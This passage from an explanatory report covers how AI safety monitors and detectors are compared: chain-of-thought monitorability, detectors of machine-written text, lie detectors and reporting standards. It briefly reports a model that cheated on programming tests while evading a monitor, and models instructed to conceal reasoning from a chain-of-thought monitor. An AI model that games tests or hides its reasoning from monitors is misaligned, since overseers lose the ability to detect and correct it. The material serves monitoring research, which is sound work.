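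A lower score can come from the target model, the monitor or the test. Training alone can change the target model enough to lower the score. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Its combined rating for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the output recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

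They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating solutions, with an FPR of 2.9%. After the model was given similar training to make its reasoning more informative, the monitor caught 37.4%, with an FPR of 3.9%. The monitor hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the target model. But the training also reduced the model's rate of cheating from 86% to 27%, so the monitor was judging a different set of cheating solutions.

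Changing how a model computes can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of loops in Ouro-1.4B from four to eight and told the model to conceal the hint. On logic puzzles, the score of the chain-of-thought-only monitor fell from 78% to 42%, although the reasoning was about as long as before. Without the instruction to conceal, the monitor's average score over all eight tasks fell only from 71.0% to 68.8%.

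This result drew interest because Astra is reportedly a looped model. The safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models are harder to monitor in general. Under ordinary conditions, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 81%, compared with 66% to 77% for six models without loops. The models also differ in their training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of looping.

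Changing the monitor can raise or lower the score. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor did better when it spent more computation on its own reasoning, and that the gain was larger when it could read the target model's chain of thought. A developer who upgraded the monitor between two releases could therefore miss that the target model had become harder to monitor.

The test can change the score even when the target model and the monitor stay the same. In the earlier hint example, the monitor found half of the 80 influenced answers and scored 0.67. Suppose the researchers replace the four options with an open question, so that the model never gives the hinted answer by luck. The hint then causes all 80 matching answers, R is 1, and a monitor that flags 40 of them scores 0.50. Filtering the questions differently can also change the score. When OpenAI released some of its test data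 and code in April 2026, it added a filter to make the results less sensitive to questions dominated by noise (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

To attribute a decrease in monitorability to the target model, a developer has to run the old and new models on the same questions with the same monitor. The length of the reasoning also matters, because longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor. According to Astra's system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning is unlikely to fully explain the decrease.

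Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its written reasoning was less incriminating, rather than because it behaved better.

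## How are detectors compared when the target model is closed?

Most of the comparisons so far used open models or came from companies testing their own. Other researchers testing detectors on a closed model can use only what the provider's API returns, so they can't run some methods and have to replace or approximate parts of others.

### What the API returns

Providers of closed models keep the weights and activations private, but they sometimes share token probabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's API reference listed log-probabilities as optional data for the messages a model writes. Customers get them for only the few most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands or more. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano.

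An option listed in the reference may not work for every model. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that a request for log-probabilities now succeeded on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini, without a useful error message. This is a customer's report, not a statement by OpenAI, but it's a good reason to test each model before planning a gray-box comparison.

Providers restrict access to the chain of thought more tightly. OpenAI offers reasoning tokens in encrypted form, so a customer's software can pass them back to the model in a later turn but can't read them. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, customers never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, but it is off by default for many models. According to an older page, Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary.

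Testing a chain-of-thought monitor on such summaries therefore partly tests the summariser. If a model writes that it will hard-code the expected outputs, but the summary includes only "getting the tests to pass", the monitor may miss cheating that it would have caught in the raw text. The tester then can't tell whether the monitor or the summary caused the miss.

| What the provider withholds | What researchers do instead | What the comparison loses |
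|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Leave out probes, or use a surrogate's activations | A test of what the target's own internals add |
| Most of each probability distribution | Use the top few values, or estimate the rest | Accuracy, by an amount that differs between methods |
| Probabilities for text the customer supplies | Compute them with a surrogate | The link to the model that wrote the text |
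| The raw chain of thought | Read a summary, or only the answer | Whatever the summary omits |
| A fixed version of the model | Save outputs as they arrive | The chance to ask that version anything else |

These substitutions are easy to overlook in published results. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) compares detectors on open Llama 3 models and closed GPT models. It reports no probe scores for the GPT models. It reports scores for a "Logits" detector on both families, but that detector uses the distribution over the whole vocabulary for Llama and only the five most likely tokens for GPT. Averaging the "Logits" scores over all the models would combine results from two different detectors under one name.

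### Scoring a text with a surrogate

Detectors of machine-written text rely on surrogate models more than any other kind of detector does. Their users often have only the text, so they need an open model to compute the probabilities.

Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text with the probabilities of likely alternatives. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, give its score as

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

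where p(x) is the probability of the text under the surrogate. At each position, the surrogate's distribution has a mean log-probability, Σ p log p, and a variance, Σ p (log p)² − (Σ p log p)², with the sums running over all the tokens that could come next. Adding up the means gives μ, and the square root of the summed variances gives σ.

Suppose a text has 100 positions, and at each one the surrogate assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible words. Then μ is −103.0 and σ is 3.65. A text that uses the most likely word 60 times, the second 25 times and the third 15 times has a log-probability of −95.8, so it scores 1.96. A text that uses them 45, 30 and 25 times scores −1.26. High scores indicate machine-written text, because language models tend to choose likely words more often than people do. A writer who chose words with the surrogate's probabilities would score 0 on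 average.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two models. Its score is

score = Σ −log p₁(xᵢ) / Σ Σ −p₁(v) log p₂(v)

where the outer sums run over the positions in the text and the inner one over every token v in the vocabulary. The numerator measures how surprising the actual words are to the first model. The denominator measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second. If the second model in the example gives the three words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 107.7, and the two texts score 0.89 and 1.00. Low scores indicate a machine. An unusual topic tends to raise both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio partly corrects for it.

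Both formulas need complete distributions for a text that the user supplies, so researchers normally run them on open models. This has led to another disagreement over terms. Bao and colleagues call Fast-DetectGPT white-box because its user has full access to the surrogate, whereas Fu and colleagues call detection with it black-box because the model that wrote the text is closed.

### One scoring model for nearly every method

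MIRAGE, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues built to test DetectAnyLLM, has about 94,000 pairs of human and machine texts. The machine texts come from 17 models, 13 of them closed. Each model polished human texts, rewrote them, or wrote new texts from their first 30 tokens. Apart from two trained text classifiers, every detector in the main comparison computes its scores with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021.

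The next table gives AUROCs for the half of the benchmark in which each model worked from its own set of human texts.

| Detector | Trained on labelled texts | New text | Polished text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| ImBD | Yes | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| DetectAnyLLM | Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The detectors all use the same scoring model, so none scores higher just because its developers had a better surrogate. ImBD and DetectAnyLLM also share their training data, so the gap between them comes from their training methods. The comparison is slightly less even for the untrained methods. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, takes its alternatives from a second model, GPT-J-6B.

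The comparison uses probabilities from GPT-Neo, which is far weaker than the target models that wrote the texts. The Likelihood detector scores below 0.5 because GPT-Neo tended to give the machine texts lower probabilities than the human ones. The same formula might do much better with probabilities from the target models, but the benchmark can't measure by how much.

The choice of surrogate also affects the gaps between detectors. Fu and colleagues retrained ImBD and DetectAnyLLM on three base models and tested them on rewritten texts from the other half of the benchmark.

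| Base model | ImBD's training method | DetectAnyLLM's training method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

DetectAnyLLM outperforms ImBD with all three base models, but its lead is largest with GPT-Neo, which Fu and colleagues used in the main results to match ImBD's original settings. Both methods perform best with the smallest base model, Qwen2-0.5B, so a surrogate's size is a poor guide to how well it works.

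DetectAnyLLM may depend less on the surrogate because its training is no longer designed to preserve a language model. It trains GPT-Neo to bring the Fast-DetectGPT score close to 0 for human texts and close to 100 for machine texts. This makes it a trained text classifier, so its lead over the original Fast-DetectGPT comes from training on labelled texts as well as from better use of probabilities.

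### Rebuilding the missing probabilities

Glimpse tries to avoid weak surrogates by running Fast-DetectGPT on the closed model itself. The API supplies the probability of each actual token and of the few most likely alternatives, and Glimpse estimates the remaining probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT's formula for μ and σ uses only the probabilities, so Glimpse doesn't have to work out which tokens they belong to.

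The simplest version assumes that the remaining probabilities shrink by a constant factor λ. If the API returns K values, the last of them is p_K and the probability left over is r, then

λ ≈ r / (p_K + r)

In an example from Bao and colleagues, the three likeliest tokens after "President" have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. That leaves 0.28 for all the other tokens, so λ, the ratio of each estimate to the one before it, is about 0.72, and the estimates for the next two tokens are 0.079 and 0.057. The other versions use either a slower decay, based on word frequencies in natural language, or a small neural network trained on an open model's distributions. In one test, setting all the missing values to zero instead lowered the average AUROC with GPT-3.5 from 0.963 to 0.931.

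Bao and colleagues tested the method on text from five closed models. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.906 with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model and 0.954 with GPT-3.5 and Glimpse. They call this a 51% improvement, meaning that the gap to a perfect score shrank by about half.

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that the latest models may be the best detectors of their own text. A stronger scoring model helped in some cases, but neither strength nor sharing a developer with the target model reliably predicted the ranking. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are larger and newer than GPT-Neo, averaged 0.787 and 0.746, while Babbage, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.919. On text from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 scored 0.924 and GPT-4 scored 0.895.

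Bao and colleagues also report that Babbage performs best at false-alarm rates below 0.1%. Their mixed test set has 450 human texts, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.22%. The claim therefore depends on how many machine texts score above the highest-scoring human text, and one unusual human text could change the result.

Glimpse also needs an API that returns probabilities for text the user supplies. Bao and colleagues used an interface that could echo a passage along with its probabilities, and they note that some closed models don't have one. The probability option in OpenAI's current API reference covers only messages the model writes, so it can be used to compute the perplexity of a new answer from the model but not to score a student's essay.

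### Asking the model more questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a lie detector that a customer can use without looking inside the model. It asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some mention lying, some are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and others have no right answer, including one in an invented language. The detector asks each question separately, resetting the conversation every time, and a logistic regression turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model has just lied.

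The researchers trained the detector on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed either to lie or to tell the truth. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. The detector was almost perfect on new questions of the same kind. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on role-playing scenarios in which lying served a goal, such as selling a pet with health problems. It scored 0.42, worse than guessing, on false answers given to please the user. Using the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written answers raised that score to 0.74.

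The detector seems to respond to a model's tendency to lie rather than to false statements themselves. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. When a conversation contained an instruction to lie but no lie yet, it could raise a false alarm. The researchers also report that it predicted future lies after two similar requests to be truthful. It estimated a 76% chance of further lying after one request and 17% after the other, but the published lying rates are 1% and 28%, so some of the figures or labels are probably swapped.

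Sam and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary mistakes in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. After the target model answers, they ask it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether its answer is correct, and record the probability of "yes" for each. They add a few other confidence measures and train a linear predictor on answers labelled right or wrong. They call this method black-box, although it normally uses token probabilities. A customer without access to these probabilities can estimate them by asking each question several times and counting the answers. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

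On the Llama models, the researchers could compare this predictor with a linear probe that reads the hidden state at the last token and was trained on the same labels. The first two datasets in the table have open-ended questions, and the others have a fixed set of answers.

| Dataset | Probe, Llama 3 8B | Questions, Llama 3 8B | Probe, Llama 3 70B | Questions, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
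| Natural Questions | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Including a 3-billion-parameter model, the questions beat the probe in 12 of 21 comparisons. The two methods had equal training labels, which is unusual, but unequal computation, since the predictor used about 50 further runs of the model and the probe used one hidden state. One of those runs can be very informative by itself. On Natural Questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's confidence after seeing its own answer had an AUROC of 0.85. The result supports using follow-up questions, but it doesn't show that activations are less useful than text, because someone with white-box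 access could ask the same questions and probe the activations after each one.

The labelling may also explain some of the high scores. On SQuAD, an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference, so a predictor can score well by recognising answers in the wrong format.

The advantage was much smaller on closed models. Detection using the questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the two open-ended datasets for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for the Llama models. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy did slightly better than the questions for both GPT models. Someone who used the Llama results to choose a detector for a closed model would have greatly overestimated its performance.

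Follow-up questions only work for someone who can query the model again. A customer with an API key can do this, but a teacher who has only an essay can't, and neither can a person who receives a suspicious message from an unknown chatbot. The customer can also reset the conversation before each question.

### When the model changes between tests

A provider can update a model without changing the name customers use for it. Suppose a researcher tests follow-up questions in March and semantic entropy in June. If the provider updated the model in May, the researcher tested the two detectors on answers from different models, and the update could explain any gap between their scores.

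Answers to the follow-up questions can reveal some changes to the model. Sam and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these answers to tell GPT-4o mini apart from three other models, with an AUROC of 0.998. Another classifier could tell Llama models with 32-bit weights from versions compressed to 4 bits, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99. It could tell the 32-bit models from 16-bit versions almost as well, which is surprising because rounding to 16 bits usually changes a model's probabilities very little. A customer could use such a classifier to check whether a provider had switched to a cheaper model, but would need saved answers from the original.

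If answers differ this much between versions, a detector trained on one may do worse on the next. Sam and colleagues trained their predictor on the 8-billion-parameter Llama's SQuAD answers and applied it to the 70-billion-parameter model. The predictor's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the larger model. Most updates presumably change a model less than that, but even a small update can move a fixed threshold's false-alarm rate far from the intended rate, as the tests of updated open models showed.

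Researchers can protect a comparison from changes to the model by collecting all the outputs, extra samples and token probabilities at once and running every detector on the saved data. This works for perplexity and semantic entropy, but not when a detector needs to put a new follow-up question to the model, because the version that gave the answers may no longer be available. Dated versions, such as the gpt-4-1106 that Bao and colleagues used, help only while the provider offers them. A surrogate such as GPT-Neo avoids this problem because anyone who keeps a copy can recompute its scores years later.

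Access can change from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's older documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned summaries, and customers who needed more had to contact the sales team. So a researcher who had tested a monitor on Claude Sonnet 3.7's full reasoning couldn't repeat the test on Claude 4 models through the ordinary API.

### What outside evaluators get

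An outside evaluator with special permission could avoid most of these problems. To compare a probe with a text monitor on a closed model, the evaluator would need saved outputs from one version, the raw chain of thought, and a way to train and run probes on the activations. The company could run the evaluator's code on its own servers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, and return only one score per output, which is enough to compute an AUROC or a TPR.

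On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment.

Evaluators working inside a company may still lack the access they need to compare detectors. The researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't have run even a detector that asks the model follow-up questions. How useful embedded evaluators are for such comparisons will depend on whether they can query the models, read the raw reasoning and run their own probes.

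## What should a published comparison report?

Belikova and Rykov argue that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in what counts as an error, which unit of text gets a label, how researchers convert and score the detector's output, and what mix of examples they contain. If the detectors also have different access to the model, readers need to know what each one received and what training it had.

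### Eight things to state

Gao, who ran the tests of locked alarm thresholds described earlier, proposes the Operational Validity Contract, a list of eight things that a claim about a monitor should specify. The list is not an adopted standard, and Gao doesn't intend it as a general format for reporting evaluations or as grounds for approving a deployment.

| Field | What the researcher states | Mistake that leaving it out allows |
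|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the monitor judges an input, a finished output, future behaviour or a cause | Presenting a monitor that predicts refusals as a detector of harm |
| Observability | Everything a text-only comparator could read at that moment | Crediting activations with information from a system prompt that the text monitor never received |
| Identity | Which related examples must stay in the same part of the data | Testing on questions or tasks from the training set |
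| Timing | Whether the monitor gives its score before or after the action | Claiming that a monitor could prevent an action when it needs to see the result first |
| Unit | What one false alarm is counted on: a message, a task or a session | Reading 5% of messages as 5% of tasks |
| Comparator | The baseline's inputs, type of model, training data and computation | Crediting activations with an advantage that came from labels |
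| Calibration | The data and the rule that set the threshold | Reporting a threshold that the researcher chose with the test labels |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and losses from interventions | Calling a detector cheap when it needs five more answers from the target model |

A comparison between access levels should state both what the text-only comparator could read and what the probe reads. Observability is easy to misread because it covers only the comparator's access. Describing the probe's access as "white-box" isn't enough, because that could mean one layer's activations or all of them.

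Gao's list has no separate fields for training labels and repeated samples, so they fall under comparator and cost. When detectors differ in access, a comparison should report each on its own line. Otherwise a reader can easily mistake the effect of labels for the effect of activations, as in *OpenHalDet*.

The cost field is hard to fill in completely. Gao measured the delay from capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter agent. The delay was too small to detect with one request at a time and was 0.067% with eight at once. These figures leave out running the probe, running the 14-billion-parameter model that supplied the text monitor's forecasts, and the time people would spend reviewing alarms. Gao lists these as unmeasured, which is more useful to a reader than leaving the field blank.

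### Three levels of claim

Gao also sorts claims about activation monitors into three levels, each of which requires the evidence for the levels before it:

- **Representation accessibility:** the information can be read from the activations. The researcher needs a probe that was final before the test and that ranks new examples better than chance.
- **Restricted predictive value:** the activations improve on a stated text-only comparator that reads at the same moment. The gain has to reach a minimum set in advance, and its confidence interval has to lie above zero.
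- **Alarm-policy validity:** the monitor supports an alarm at a stated false-alarm rate. The researcher needs a threshold from independent calibration data, enough test cases, a TPR above a minimum set in advance, and a measured FPR within the budget.

A program assigns the level from saved results. None of Gao's four settings reached the alarm level. The monitors for high-stakes messages and refusals reached the middle level, while both agent monitors stayed at the lowest level because adding activations to the text monitor did not reliably improve it. The middle-level monitors could not have gone higher even with excellent detection, because Gao had not fixed the required number of test cases beforehand, and a researcher can't correct that after seeing the results.

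Because the levels are cumulative, a probe that has no gain over the best text classifier stays at the lowest level, even if it catches exactly as many bad outputs, keeps within its false-alarm budget and takes almost no compute to run. An operator might reasonably choose that probe, so the levels suit research claims about activations better than they suit decisions about which detector to use.

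Gao's levels exclude the separate question of whether acting on an alarm helps. A correct warning can still lead to a bad intervention. Gao cites earlier work in which a predictor of agents' failures had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its warnings could make the agents succeed less often.

### What other reporting schemes ask about access

Broader schemes for reporting AI evaluations mostly describe how a model was tested, which is not enough to compare detectors. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about benchmarks, models and test runs in a single record, and applies this scheme to about 102,000 published results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, most often the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.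 The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled.

The records include whether a model's weights are public, but the published field lists have no entry for what a detector could read. Unless someone added this as an extra detail, two detectors could have complete records that don't show that one read text and the other read activations.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and database that supplies much of the data on test runs. It illustrates why settings matter with LLaMA 65B, an older open model that scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The format includes an "access mode" field, but this records whether the tester used a hosted API or ran the model locally. A probe and a text monitor could therefore both be listed as "local".

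*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) includes a template that requires evaluators to report whether they had black-box or white-box access, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how much time, computation and money they had. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for each item. Access averaged 0.35, with seven reports giving minimal information about it and none giving a full account. However, the template covers the evaluator's access to the model, not the detector's, and an evaluator with white-box access may test a detector that reads only text.

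Other general schemes include the questionnaire in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) and the short summaries that *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *EvalCards* and *Evaluation Cards* are separate schemes, although Dhar worked on both.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs tests of detectors for machine-written text. Under the plan for its current challenge (NIST, 2026), every detector gets only a passage of text. Teams must finish training and tuning before they submit their systems, and NIST then runs them on its own servers with test data that no team has seen. Teams also have to describe their base model, training data and expected computing needs. They don't have to report what access their detector had to the target model, because the rules give every team the same access.

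The plan ranks detectors by AUROC and the Brier score, which NIST (2025) also used in its earlier pilot study. It doesn't require a threshold or an FPR, so the winning detector could be useless to a teacher who can tolerate very few false accusations. These rules apply only to one competition and aren't a standard for the field. The schedule on NIST's *GenAI* page lists the main evaluation phases without dates.

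Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 regulations, company policies and other governance frameworks, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

### A worked report

In an invented example, a team tests two hallucination detectors on 500 answers from one open model, 100 of which are wrong. The first detector has black-box access and uses sampling, measuring how much five more answers contradict the original one. The second is a probe with white-box access.

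| Item | Sampling detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Wrong answers, as judged by a person with a reference answer | Same |
| Receives | Question, answer and five further answers | Activations at the answer's last token |
| Timing | After the answer, before the user sees it | Same |
| Training labels | None | 2,000 answers |
| Extra samples per output | 5 | 0 |
| Separation of data | No question in more than one part of the data | Same |
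| Alarm unit | One answer | Same |
| Threshold source | Fifth-highest score of 200 acceptable calibration answers | Same rule |
| AUROC | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.84) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) |
| TPR | 40/100 = 40% (30% to 50%) | 55/100 = 55% (45% to 65%) |
| FPR | 8/400 = 2.0% (0.9% to 3.9%) | 12/400 = 3.0% (1.6% to 5.2%) |
| Computation per answer | About 225 extra tokens from the target model | Under 10,000 multiplications |
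| Not measured | Time to review alarms | Same |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. The threshold rule is the order-statistic bound for a 5% budget at 95% confidence. Of the 100 wrong answers, 34 set off both detectors, 21 set off only the probe, and 6 set off only the sampling detector. This gives a paired interval of about 5 to 25 points for the 15-point difference in TPR. The table gives counts as well as percentages so that an operator can calculate how many alarms would be correct at a different error rate.

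| Sentence | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|
| "At thresholds set for a 5% budget, the probe caught more wrong answers on this test than the sampling detector did." | Yes |
| "We are 95% confident that the probe flags at most 5% of acceptable answers." | Yes, for new questions from the same source as the calibration questions |
| "Access to activations raises the TPR by 15 points." | No, because the probe also had 2,000 labels |
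| "The probe finds errors that a reader of the text would miss." | No, because the team tested no strong text reader |
| "The probe is cheaper." | Only for computation per answer, since the probe needed labels and raised more false alarms |

The upper end of the probe's FPR interval is above 5%. This is consistent with the 95% confidence statement because the interval is based only on the 400 test answers, while the confidence statement comes from the calibration data.

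The team could train a text classifier on the same 2,000 labels to find out whether the activations helped. Suppose this classifier catches 52 of the 100 wrong answers at a similar FPR. The probe catches 11 that the classifier misses, and the classifier catches 8 that the probe misses. The probe's lead is now 3 points, with an interval from about −6 to 12, so the team can no longer say that the activations improve on text. The probe's own results have not changed, but the claim drops to the lowest of Gao's levels, that the information can be read from the activations.

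### Small teams and private data

One objection to detailed reports is that small teams don't have time to write them. Reuel and colleagues share this concern, writing that checklists demand a lot of attention and duplicate work, and that earlier documentation of this kind has had little uptake. Their scheme therefore accepts partial records and collects what it can automatically. Batzner and colleagues also require few fields, and provide software that converts the logs of three common evaluation programs into their format. But software can't recover facts that nobody logged, and these logs probably don't include a probe's training labels or the alarm unit.

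Lack of resources isn't the main reason for the gaps in published reports, at least for evaluations of models. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which the developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

The invented report fits in 13 rows, and the team would know every entry by the end of the experiment. Collecting the calibration examples and training the text classifier take more work than writing them up. A team without the resources to train the classifier can leave it out, say so and make the weaker claim.

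Private test data is a harder problem because users' conversations may be confidential and harmful prompts could help attackers. The format by Batzner and colleagues puts prompts and outputs in an optional file separate from the overall scores, so a team can publish the scores alone. But readers then can't check the calculations or try a different false-alarm budget.

A better compromise is to release the scores and labels without the texts. The file would have one row per output, with a random identifier for the question or task, the part of the data it belongs to, the label and each detector's score. Anyone could then recompute the AUROC, the thresholds, both error rates and the paired intervals. Gao's published files allow a similar check, in which a program recomputes the reported metrics and claim levels from saved predictions. Recomputing the results checks the arithmetic but not the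 earlier steps, such as how the agents behaved or how Gao extracted the activations.

Readers of such a file also can't check whether the labels are right or whether a detector relied on a shortcut. Adding a few harmless measurements would help, such as the length of each answer, which could let outsiders discover that a detector such as EigenScore was partly measuring length. Releasing activations instead of the texts would be risky, because the researchers who tested verbalizers trained a model to reconstruct input text from Llama's activations.

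For confidential details about the evaluation itself, Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which at least lets readers see that something is missing.

A team can also keep its test data private and score detectors that others submit, as NIST does. NIST reserves the right never to release its full test set. A host comparing levels of access this way would have to supply activations to the probes and additional model answers to the sampling detectors. Outsiders would still have to trust the host's labels unless an independent reviewer checked a random sample of them.
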